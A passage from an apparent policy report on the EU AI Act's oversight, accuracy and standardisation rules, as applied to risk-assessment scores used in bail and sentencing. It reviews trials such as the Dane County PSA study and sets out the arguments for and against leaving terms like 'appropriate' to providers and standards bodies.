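The full trial was more than twice as large and had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that judges moved modestly but significantly towards the recommendations. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58 per cent received a signature bond without the score and 45 per cent with it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Across all risk ratings, 28 per cent of people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. That difference was not significant, nor were the differences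 in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA did not distinguish well between risky and safe people. People with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that the type of bail hardly affected behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect judge using a perfect score could have prevented few crimes.

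The trial's design may have hidden some of the score's influence. The same judges decided cases with and without printouts, so they could have learned which factors the PSA counts and applied them when they had no printout. That would make the two groups of decisions more alike.

### The score alone against the judge alone

Judges in Dane County never set bail by the formula alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out what would have happened if they had. The researchers knew how people behaved when judges released them on signature bonds. For people who would have been released under the formula but were required by a judge to post cash, they calculated the best and worst possible results.

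The formula was harsher than the judges, favouring cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while judges imposed it in 25 per cent. Even on the most generous assumptions, the formula would have produced more false positives than the judges did, especially among non-white defendants. It did not offset this with significantly fewer false negatives.

Which system is better depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges alone were preferable unless a false negative was at least about three times as bad as a false positive. For missed court dates, judges alone were clearly preferable only if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. Outside those ranges, the data did not show which was better. The researchers tried every ratio from 1 to 100 in either direction and found none at which the formula was clearly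 better.

They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer systems have since overtaken, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judges and produced more false positives.

The judges' freedom to reject the formula protected defendants, since automatic use would have forced more people to post bail needlessly. But judges who never saw the formula did about as well as those who did, so not adopting it would have protected defendants about as well.

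A better tool might reverse the comparison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more complex model on past bail cases. Judges had released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk, and had given too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Judges who often overrode such a model could lose much of this benefit.

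Research beyond the courts points to the same problem. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. Improving a tool's accuracy can therefore make its human overseer less useful, or even harmful, unless the overseer also gets better at knowing when to intervene.

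### Virginia, where judges used the score less over time

In 2003 Virginia introduced a sentencing score meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's finding that judges changed their sentences at first but later relied on the score less. Economists have found a similar pattern in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

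Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the score. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, cites an earlier version of the study as showing lower imprisonment "without loss to public safety", which is more favourable than the later accounts.

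Unlike the Dane County trial, the simulation has to assume that people whom judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some people for good reasons that the score did not capture, such as a credible threat against a witness, the simulation underestimates how much crime they would have committed if released.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges' departures from the score varied with the defendant's age, marital status, employment and race. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants received longer ones. Judges were using their discretion partly to show mercy, which is one reason for having a human in charge, and perhaps partly out of prejudice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* notes that strict use of the score would have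 lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to those of others. Youth raises the statistical risk of reoffending, but many judges see it as a reason to be lenient.

A low rate of deference to risk scores is not necessarily good. Virginia judges who ignored the score were not showing automation bias, but they sent some people to prison whom the legislature had wanted to keep out.

MDRC, an American research organisation, found that most changes in release conditions in Mecklenburg County happened before staff had completed the PSA report, so seeing the score could have had at most a small effect on judges. Simply comparing the years before and after the county's reforms would have made the score appear responsible for changes it could not have caused.

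### Which judges override well

Averages can hide large differences in how judges use the same score. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who received cases at random, so their results could be compared. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of these judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations when they used their discretion, while others did worse.

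To find out why, the researchers searched the case files for facts that the algorithm did not use. The more successful judges tended to notice facts that helped predict misconduct. They were much less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this did little to predict misconduct.

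Sixty-two judges are too few to settle what makes a good overseer. Still, the study suggests that showing judges which of their reasons for overriding the score later proved sound would be more useful training than a general warning about automation bias. The study also shows the limits of judging oversight by a court's average. If half the judges improve on the tool and half do worse than it, the average may show no effect, even though a defendant's chances depend on which judge he gets.

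### Experiments with volunteers

Laboratory studies give researchers more control because everyone can judge the same defendants with the same information, but most participants are ordinary people recruited online, not judges. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people who received a risk score made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still significantly less accurate than the score itself. Seeing the score lowered false positive rates for both black and white defendants, though its effects on the two groups differed for high-risk defendants.

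These volunteers usually had no relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Their best strategy may have been to copy a good score, so every departure looks like a failure of oversight. Judges often have extra information, which can make departing from the score sensible. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether judges should follow a score, though they are good evidence about how people weigh one.

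Another experiment is directly relevant to the Act's transparency rules. Biermann, Horton and Walter gave participants advice from a biased algorithm. Walter's policy brief reports that a simple explanation of the algorithm helped more of them recognise the bias but did not improve their decisions. Feedback on past decisions improved both their ability to recognise the bias and their decisions.

Courts would struggle to provide such feedback because they cannot see which detentions were needless. A judge who heard only about releases that went wrong would learn to be harsher. A court could correct for this by also telling her how many of the people she released despite a high score stayed out of trouble.

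### What the wider reviews add

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 field studies in 2019. Their results, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report them, look much better than the Dane County trial's. After courts and other agencies began using risk assessment tools, the odds of incarceration fell by 37% and the odds of reoffending by 15%. If 50 of every 100 people had previously gone to jail, for example, a 37% drop in the odds would bring that to about 39.

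Viljoen and colleagues nevertheless rated the strength of this evidence as low, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Many compared a place before and after it adopted a tool, or compared people assessed with a tool to people assessed without one. Counties often adopt a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people, so it is easy in such studies to mistake the effect of the whole reform for that of the tool.

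In 2024 Spencer Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on whether risk assessment tools affect racial or ethnic groups differently in practice. They found little evidence of different effects, but also few high-quality studies. Such a finding does not show that the tools are fair, because researchers would also find no effect if a court used a score that left an existing racial gap unchanged.

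### Whether judges rely on scores too much

Research on people and algorithms has led critics to doubt that human oversight works. The best known, Ben Green, examined 41 policies from around the world and argued in 2022 that they rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Wilson and colleagues also quote his warning that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. A government can answer any complaint about a bad score by pointing out that a person made the final decision.

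Walter agrees that people often fail as overseers, and distinguishes two ways they do. Some leave wrong advice uncorrected. In one British study, police believed a facial recognition system was right three times as often as it was. Others replace good advice with something worse, as American judges have done when they overruled recommendations in ways that hurt defendants.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, is more cautious about the evidence. He warns that overseers are fallible and may lack the skill, the time or the right incentives. But he thinks no one can judge their reliability in general, because people trust algorithms too much in some settings and too little in others. He therefore wants institutions designed on the assumption that overseers may fail, with measures such as written justifications, decisions by more than one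 person and tests of each local use.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the available evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores or treat them as a shortcut. Judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the score's influence fell over time. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) likewise reports a finding that New York City judges do not follow assessment recommendations and are not consistent across races.

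The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi examine how often judges defer to scores, while Green argues that people cannot reliably tell good scores from bad ones. Judges can resist scores and still be poor at finding errors in them. In Dane County, judges rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations they saw, yet Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing the score helped them reject the right ones.

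The field evidence weakens one part of the critics' case, the concern that judges will simply follow the scores. But it also shows that judges sometimes relied on the scores without any benefit. In Dane County, the rating of 5 led judges to demand cash from 13 more people in every hundred, and the trial found no resulting reduction in crime.

Human oversight does sometimes work. Walter cites work by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff in a real workplace overruled many erroneous recommendations. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the research as a whole as mixed. This evidence suggests that a right to override guarantees very little by itself. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly warns that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes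 and should not become a way to avoid accountability (EDPS, 2025).

European legislators cannot learn from this research how European judges behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covered mainly studies in English, and nearly all of the work on risk scores comes from the United States. The Dane County trial was about cash bail in a single county. A European judge may instead be choosing between detention and supervision, or reading a report from a prison psychologist years after the crime. European judges could therefore rely on scores more or less than American judges do.

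### When a checklist and a test of outcomes disagree

Whether a court's oversight of risk scores counts as effective can depend on whether it is assessed with a checklist or an experiment. The sample checklist from Langer and colleagues covers whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has enough training and has a stop button.

A court can meet all three conditions and still make worse decisions than the software would have made alone. Suppose a court handles 1,000 cases with a tool whose recommendation is wrong in 300 of them, and trained judges override it 200 times. If 80 of these overrides correct a mistake and 120 introduce one, the court ends up with 340 mistakes. If 120 correct a mistake and 80 introduce one, it ends up with 260. The training records, the screens and the override rate of 20 per cent are identical in both cases. The court would therefore pass the checklist in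 both, but it would pass a test of outcomes only in the second.

Conversely, a small court might fail the checklist because it has no formal training programme or written oversight policy, but have an experienced judge who reads every file and catches most of the tool's errors.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose defining oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which favours testing outcomes. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, a person corrects bad outputs and trusts good ones well enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

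Even this definition leaves open what to compare the results with. The Dane County trial gives different answers to different tests:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could judges reject the recommendation? | Yes, and they often did. |
| Did judges do better than the score alone would have done? | Yes, mainly by demanding cash needlessly from fewer people. |
| Did judges make fewer mistakes with the score than without it? | No significant change. |
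| Did seeing the score help judges reject the right recommendations? | No significant change. |
| Did the score reduce crime, missed court dates or days in jail? | No significant change. |

A provider could cite the first two rows as proof of effective oversight, while a defence lawyer could cite the other three to argue that the court should stop using the tool. Article 14 does not specify a comparison, but its purpose of reducing risk to fundamental rights is a strong reason to consider the third row, because a defendant bears the tool's risks without any benefit if judges do equally well without it.

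Sterz and colleagues offer a way to diagnose failed oversight. They argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions and the right intentions. Judges in Dane County had full legal power over bail. But if bail changes the behaviour of only one person in twenty, they had little power over crime, and if the PSA sorted people poorly, it added little to their knowledge. More training about automation bias would not have fixed either problem.

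### Testing oversight before relying on it

Walter proposes making tests of human oversight a compulsory part of the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. The simplest tests would compare the results under human oversight with the results without any human intervention. If oversight did not prevent harm, or added new bias, nobody could rely on it as a safeguard. Green goes further and asks public bodies for evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

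The proposal contains no such duty. Laux sees merit in the idea but concludes that it would be "too much" to read one into the proposal, and legislators did not add one to the final text of Article 14. The European Parliament came closest to addressing Walter's concern. It wanted to add to the article that people should not interfere with a system if this would increase the risks or harm its performance, but the final Act does not include this.

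The PSA would also have passed Walter's simplest test of oversight, because judges in Dane County did better than the formula alone. But the court gained nothing from the tool, so a test for criminal justice would need a third group of cases, in which judges decide without the score.

Such a test is feasible. Dane County ran one by controlling who saw a printout, without letting software decide anyone's case. But a provider can hardly run one before selling its product, because no court is using it yet. The provider could instead give judges old files with known outcomes, though only for people whom a court had released. Langer and colleagues also stress that oversight depends on the people, the task and the working conditions, so results from one court might not apply in another.

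Researchers would also need roughly 60,000 cases to detect a change of one percentage point in a crime rate of 27 per cent. A small court will never have that many, so it would have to rely on nationwide research trials or on studies that count overlooked errors in test files, which need fewer cases. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist routinely and an empirical test only where the checklist gives no clear answer. This seems too lenient for reoffending scores, because a well-run court can answer every item clearly even while its judges override the wrong scores.

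A failed test would also have a different consequence in court than elsewhere. Walter suggests that the law should limit or prohibit human oversight where it makes decisions worse. In a factory, that could mean letting the machine run without interference, but in a criminal court it would mean letting a formula decide whether someone goes to jail. Few legal systems would accept that even if the formula were more accurate, so if judges cannot use a score well, the realistic remedy is to stop giving it to them.

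## Who decides what the terms mean: providers, standards bodies, the Commission and courts

Under the proposal, the company that makes a tool for scoring the risk of reoffending first decides how accurate the score must be before a prison or court may use it. Technical committees can then publish a more exact rule, and a regulator or court may later overrule the company. Critics object that this leaves choices about people's liberty to companies and private committees. Defenders answer that the EU has regulated products this way for decades, and that no parliament could set accuracy figures for every use of AI.

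### From the wording of Article 15 to a product on sale

Suppose a company wants to sell a prison service a tool that scores people's risk of reoffending. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the company has to turn that phrase into a test. It might choose the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, and set its own pass mark at 0.65. If the tool scores 0.70, the company can write in its technical file that the accuracy is appropriate. The proposal does not require a higher pass mark, such as 0.75, which the tool would fail.

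A harmonised standard could take this choice away from the provider. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write the standard, and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that its product meets the matching legal requirement. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), the CERRE report that proposed human accuracy as a minimum, describes the request the Commission adopted in May 2023. The Commission asked for ways to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels" specific to certain systems and their purpose.

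In theory, a provider may ignore the standard and interpret Article 15 for itself. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that many will, because following a standard is cheaper and legally safer. They call CEN and CENELEC arguably the most important actors in the draft Act, although its text mentions neither. If no suitable standard exists, the Commission can issue "common specifications", and a provider that departs from these must justify its alternative.

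The next step is the conformity assessment, which the provider of a police or court tool carries out alone. The provider checks its quality management system, technical file and plan for monitoring the product after sale against the law or the standard, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. On a tool that predicts reoffending, the mark would mean that the provider itself considers the tool accurate enough.

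Much of this check concerns procedure and paperwork. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the final Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Only a minority directly addressed a risk specific to AI. Most required a process or a document, such as instructions that give the provider's contact details. The count does not measure importance, since the single requirement of accuracy may matter more to a prisoner than ten requirements about records. But a provider could work through most of the requirements without checking whether any score was right.

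Once the tool is on sale, a market surveillance authority can reject the company's reading of "appropriate" and order it to correct or withdraw the product. It can also act against a tool that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights. For police and court tools, the final Act gives this job to data protection authorities or to bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. But the Act keeps the registration of police tools in a non-public part of the EU database, so outsiders who might report a problem may not know a tool exists.

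Courts make the final decision on what the terms mean. A company can challenge an order in a national court, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice what "appropriate" means. A defendant might raise the same question when contesting a sentence, but the criminal court would first have to accept that a breach of product law affects the sentence. A binding answer could come years after the first prisoners received their scores.

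### Why critics object to this delegation

Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues object in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021) that words such as "appropriate", "suitable" and "acceptable" let providers decide politically charged matters. For such decisions, fundamental rights law requires a state that interferes with a right to show that the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. Before jailing someone because of a score, a court should therefore ask whether supervision would protect the public well enough. A provider can check its system's AUC against a pass mark without considering that question.

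The group also points out that the proposal does not require a provider deciding which risks are acceptable to consult the people who will bear the remaining risk. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation assessing the risks of processing personal data must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned.

One of the group's examples is a tool that identifies teenagers who need therapy to reduce their risk of offending. In practice, its results also affect whether they can get public benefits or a place in education, even though no court has convicted them. A teenager wrongly flagged might attend a few unnecessary therapy sessions under the first use but lose a college place under the second. Smuha and colleagues doubt that the average provider has the expertise to consider all the ways its system could affect people's rights.

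The group also has little faith in the CE mark. The manufacturer PIP sold more than 400,000 breast implants worldwide that contained cheap industrial silicone, in violation of the mark. Such medical devices need an outside certifier's approval, so the group considers self-certification even less reassuring. The scandal also weakens the case for the group's own proposal that independent bodies check more systems before sale. Such a body might catch a company that lied about its test results, but it would still need to know what level of accuracy to demand.

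Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concentrate on the standards bodies. Even technical safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable. Yet consumer organisations struggle to afford to take part, the European Parliament has no binding veto over the standards, and most people affected by AI systems have no experience of standardisation. Prisoners are an extreme case, since few could send an expert to years of committee meetings.

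The two scholars also warn of a constitutional problem. Under the doctrine from the 1958 *Meroni* cases, EU institutions may not hand broad discretionary powers to outside bodies. Standards for trampolines have survived under this doctrine, but a standard that settles questions of fundamental rights would be harder to reconcile with it.

Their complaint that standards are not freely available has since lost some of its force. Standards are under copyright and usually cost a few hundred euros each, so a defence lawyer might have to pay to read the rule that a tool follows. In March 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission had been wrong to refuse free access to several toy standards. The ruling makes it harder to keep the text of standards from prisoners, though it gives prisoners no part in writing them.

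In *Expert opinion*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Edwards (2022) finds that the draft Act gives the people affected by AI systems no say at any stage. Providers need not consult them before certifying a system, "unelected industry-dominated technical bodies" write the standards without their input, and they cannot complain under the Act if a system later violates their rights. Edwards suggests citizens' juries, more money for civil society groups and an EU ombudsman for AI.

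She also acknowledges that outside certification is expensive, may hold back innovation and could drive companies to countries with weaker rules, so she would consider regular audits after release as an alternative. The final Act meets one of her demands by letting anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but it does not give affected people a seat on the committees.

### The case for general terms

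Defining a term exactly in legislation can do more harm than leaving it open. If the Commission had required an accuracy of at least 70 per cent in 2021, a blanket prediction that nobody in Broward County would commit a violent crime would have passed, while COMPAS's predictions of reoffending of any kind would have failed. The same 70 per cent would be dangerously low for software that controls a water supply.

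Several rules in the proposed Act needed changing before any provider had to follow them. The proposal required data to be "free of errors" and "complete", which Smuha and colleagues themselves called potentially unrealistic. Legislators added "to the best extent possible". They also dropped the requirement that overseers "fully understand" a system, and replaced the Commission's list of AI techniques with a general definition of AI.

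Even a sensible accuracy figure can become outdated. Schnurr considers a case in which one company releases a system far more accurate than any other. If its accuracy immediately became the legal minimum, every rival product would be unlawful, deployers would lose what they had spent on older systems, and other companies would have no time to catch up. An open term lets the minimum rise once better performance has become normal.

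Companies make a similar argument about the speed of change. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. A small legal technology firm said that new AI models appear every two months, while legislators might meet three times in half a year. The software company SAP wanted more left to manufacturers' common sense, arguing that the law cannot foresee every use.

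Both firms would benefit from more freedom, but some of the Act's defenders also value standards. Michael Kolain, who works for a German digital rights organisation and opposes reopening the Act, told the researchers that a programmer knows what to build from a standard but not from the law alone. On this view, standards bodies do a job that legislators would do badly, and a technical committee can revise its text without a new vote in Parliament.

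The EU has used this method before. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius trace much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety that has served as a model for many EU laws. The law on toys, for example, sets general safety requirements, while separate standards cover trampolines, chemistry sets and games that involve smells, so members of parliament don't need to know how strong a trampoline's springs should be.

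The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that all stakeholders in a participating country can comment on a draft standard during its public enquiry, even if they do not belong to the national standards body. A prison reform charity, for example, could object to a proposed accuracy measure at this stage.

Fundamental rights law also relies on open terms, such as "necessary" and "proportionate". These are no more precise than "appropriate", yet judges apply them every day and would not do better with a fixed formula. The critics' stronger complaint is therefore that the provider decides what "appropriate" means, in a file that the defendant has no right to read, whereas a judge hears both sides and publishes reasons.

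### Applying both arguments to a reoffending score

The defenders are right about much of the technical work, because statisticians know better than legislators how many cases a test needs and how to calculate a margin of error. Schnurr suggests that a general standard could require providers to keep test data separate from training data, give them a list of recognised accuracy measures, and define how to test a system together with any people who work with it. Such rules would stop a company from relying on a single flattering figure without requiring a committee to decide how many harmless people a court may jail.

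Setting a pass mark is harder to treat as a technical question. If a committee required an AUC of at least 0.70, OxRec would pass in Sweden and narrowly fail in the Netherlands. At 0.65, it would pass in both. The lower mark might keep OxRec, whose formula is published, available to Dutch prisons, but it would also admit secret tools that are no more accurate. To choose between the marks, the committee would have to weigh an open formula against a few extra points of accuracy.

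Setting the threshold for calling someone "high risk" is even less of an engineering question, because it means weighing needless detentions against missed reoffenders. The critics have the better case here, and it would make little difference whether the expert who chose the threshold worked for the provider or for CEN.

The comparison with toys also fails on buyers' incentives. Parents who buy a trampoline want their child to be safe, so a manufacturer whose products cause injuries will lose customers. A prison service that buys a risk score is not harmed by false positives and usually cannot detect them. It will complain mostly about people who reoffended after a low score. A standard shaped by suppliers and their customers could therefore come to favour over-prediction, even if everyone on the committee acts in good faith.

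### Standards and guidelines at the end of 2026

Whether standards will supply the detail depends on what they contain. The European Commission has asked for standards on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. In 2021 it expected the first ones in 2024 or 2025. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the published standards and those still in development. Two CEN-CENELEC drafts, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

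| Subject | Document | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Evaluation methods | prEN 18281 | In development |

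The one finished standard in the table does little to define the disputed terms. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October. Quality management concerns how a company organises its work, such as who approves a design and who keeps the records, so a company could do it well and still sell a system that produces inaccurate scores.

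The draft standard on human oversight is more relevant to the dispute, but it may remain as general as Article 14. According to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), a notice from Serbia's standards institute, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and is "not specific to any particular sector". This seriously weakens the comparison with toy law, where the general requirements lead to a standard written for trampolines. The maker of a reoffending score may consult both the article and the standard and still have to decide for itself how much time a parole officer needs for each file.

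The same could happen with accuracy. Schnurr mentions work on accuracy standards for particular technologies, such as software that processes language or images. Typical reoffending scores use neither technology, because they are calculated from a short table of facts about a person. A standard for image recognition would not help a provider weigh false positives against false negatives in a bail decision.

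CEN and CENELEC have also weakened the public enquiry to save time. A formal vote normally follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the AI standards can skip that vote if the outcome of the enquiry is positive, and that the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. The two bodies describe the measure as exceptional and temporary. Until the next version appears, however, companies could rely on a text that leaves a well-founded objection from a prisoners' group unaddressed.

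The European Ombudsman has also criticised the secrecy of the process. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the work more open. According to the Ombudsman, the case followed questions the complainant put to the Commission in December 2024 and January 2025, asking, among other things, which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the experts on their joint AI committee are. The Ombudsman handles complaints about EU institutions and cannot rewrite a standard or order the Commission to do so.

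Civil society has more formal influence at the Commission, though only as an adviser. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs on 16 November, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe to represent non-commercial views and one from an AI company to represent commercial views.

The Commission is also writing guidelines. The final Act gave it until 2 February 2026 to explain which systems count as high-risk, but it was still consulting on a draft until 23 June. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes a passage in the draft that keeps a system in the high-risk class even when a human is involved, if that person cannot in practice overturn its output. This would stop providers from avoiding the requirements by adding a nominal reviewer. The passage matters less for reoffending scores, because the final Act always treats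 a system listed in Annex III as high-risk if it profiles people.

These guidelines cover which systems must be accurate but don't set the level of accuracy required. The Commission can issue further guidelines on the requirements themselves, which could explain what "appropriate" means for court tools. Such guidelines would be quicker to write than a standard and easier for the public to influence, but they would not bind the Court of Justice.

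### Why missing standards delayed the law

By late 2025, companies risked having to comply in August 2026 without knowing what the standards would require. A small legal technology firm told Hacker and colleagues that the standards would probably arrive in the same month the duties took effect. Without them, it said, smaller companies would face huge legal costs. Large companies can pay lawyers to interpret "appropriate", so the missing detail gave them an advantage over small ones.

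The Commission responded in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus. It proposed that the duties begin once it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates alone, which moved the start for police and court tools to December 2027. The duties will therefore apply from then even if no accuracy standard is ready.

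Some civil society groups had opposed any delay. Jürgen Bering, of the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, told the researchers that authorities would be lenient at first even without a delay, and argued that a formal postponement would prevent them from pursuing deliberate and very serious violations. Kolain accused large technology companies of slowing the process down and then citing the delay as a reason for more time. If there had to be relief, he preferred two years of lenient enforcement for small and medium-sized companies.

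Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, is dissatisfied for the opposite reason. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because the legislators mainly gave themselves more time.

The delay supports the critics on one point, because late standards would not have been a reason to postpone the law if providers could have applied the general terms with confidence. Defenders can fairly reply that good standards take time to write and that a rushed one could do lasting damage. But the burden of waiting falls on the people affected, because prisons can go on using reoffending scores in the meantime without the Act's high-risk safeguards.

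### General principles or separate rules for each field

Schnurr would have general rules set a minimum for accuracy and require every provider to disclose what its system can and cannot do, which circumstances create risks, and how to interpret its output. Standards or guidelines for each field would set the measures and thresholds, and specify whether the field needs models that people can follow directly or whether explanations after the fact are enough.

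Field-level rules would set most of the requirements for reoffending scores. They could require a published formula, which the general rules leave open. Schnurr would start from the Act's list of high-risk areas and divide the broad ones where necessary, but warns that too many separate rules could fragment the system. CERRE's members include technology companies, and Amazon and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the project, though CERRE attributes the conclusions to Schnurr alone.

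Hacker and colleagues address a different problem, which is that companies often have to satisfy several laws at once. A maker of medical AI, for example, must comply with both the AI Act and the law on medical devices. For medical devices, lifts and toys, the final Act's requirements apply directly, on top of existing product law. For cars and aircraft, the Commission is supposed to work the requirements into each sector's rules. The study, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned and the German AI Association supported, recommends moving towards the approach used for cars and aircraft.

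Schnurr, like Hacker and colleagues, accepts that one general text cannot settle what "appropriate" means in every field. Schnurr would add the detail through standards and guidelines under the AI Act, whereas Hacker and colleagues would leave more of the high-risk rules to sector law. Schnurr's approach needs no new legislation and would keep similar products under similar rules. The sectoral approach makes more use of regulators who already know a field, but companies that sell to several sectors could face different demands in each.

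Neither plan fits criminal justice well. The model for cars and aircraft offers little help because the EU has no product law for reoffending scores that the Commission could move the requirements into. The study also recommends a separate EU law on AI in employment, which is a closer precedent. A similar law for criminal justice would let elected legislators decide how to weigh needless detention against missed reoffenders. Schnurr's approach could leave that decision to a technical committee.

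National parliaments could also set rules, since they already decide when courts may detain people. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the Act might stop countries from setting their own stricter rules for AI. A national law on when a judge may rely on a score would probably run less risk of being blocked than one on how companies must build the software.

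## What specific rules for criminal justice would say, and how other fields compare

A parliament that wanted rules for reoffending scores could start from criminal procedure, which already gives defendants rights that buyers of products such as lifts and toys don't need. The AI Act leaves those rights in place but doesn't explain what they require of a score. Applying them to scores would settle some of the questions that the terms "transparent", "accurate" and "overseen" leave open.

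### What a fair trial requires of a risk score

The presumption of innocence obliges the state to treat a defendant as innocent until a court convicts him, but it still allows courts to predict what he might do. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a court detain a suspect where this is reasonably necessary to stop him offending or fleeing, and judges estimated those risks long before software did. The presumption matters more for which facts go into the estimate. If police arrested a man twice and prosecutors never charged him, a tool that counts both arrests raises his risk score because of unproven accusations.

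Fair Trials' *EU Commission ‘AI Act’ Consultation* (2021), a response from an international organisation that campaigns for the right to a fair trial, describes such a tool in Amsterdam. The city's Top400 list is meant to identify the young people most likely to commit crimes. Its criteria include arrests without charge, absence from school and earlier police surveillance. Young Dutch Moroccan men make up a third of the list.

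Equality of arms means that the defence must be able to present its case without a serious disadvantage compared with the prosecution. Fair Trials cites judgments of the European Court of Human Rights under which defendants should normally have full access to their case file and a chance to comment on the evidence, including when a court decides on pre-trial detention. A 2012 EU directive allows the authorities to withhold some material, but Fair Trials points out that a company's commercial interests are not a valid reason for withholding it. By this standard, a defendant should see at least what the judge sees. He arguably needs the formula too, because without it he can dispute only the inputs, as Eric Loomis found.

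Defendants can also expect a court to judge them as individuals, but a score reflects how often people who resemble them reoffended. Judges generalise too, for instance when they assume that a man with a steady job is a lower risk, so the law cannot sensibly forbid all generalising. It can give defendants a chance to show that the generalisation does not fit them, and require the tool to use the facts about them that its makers found important.

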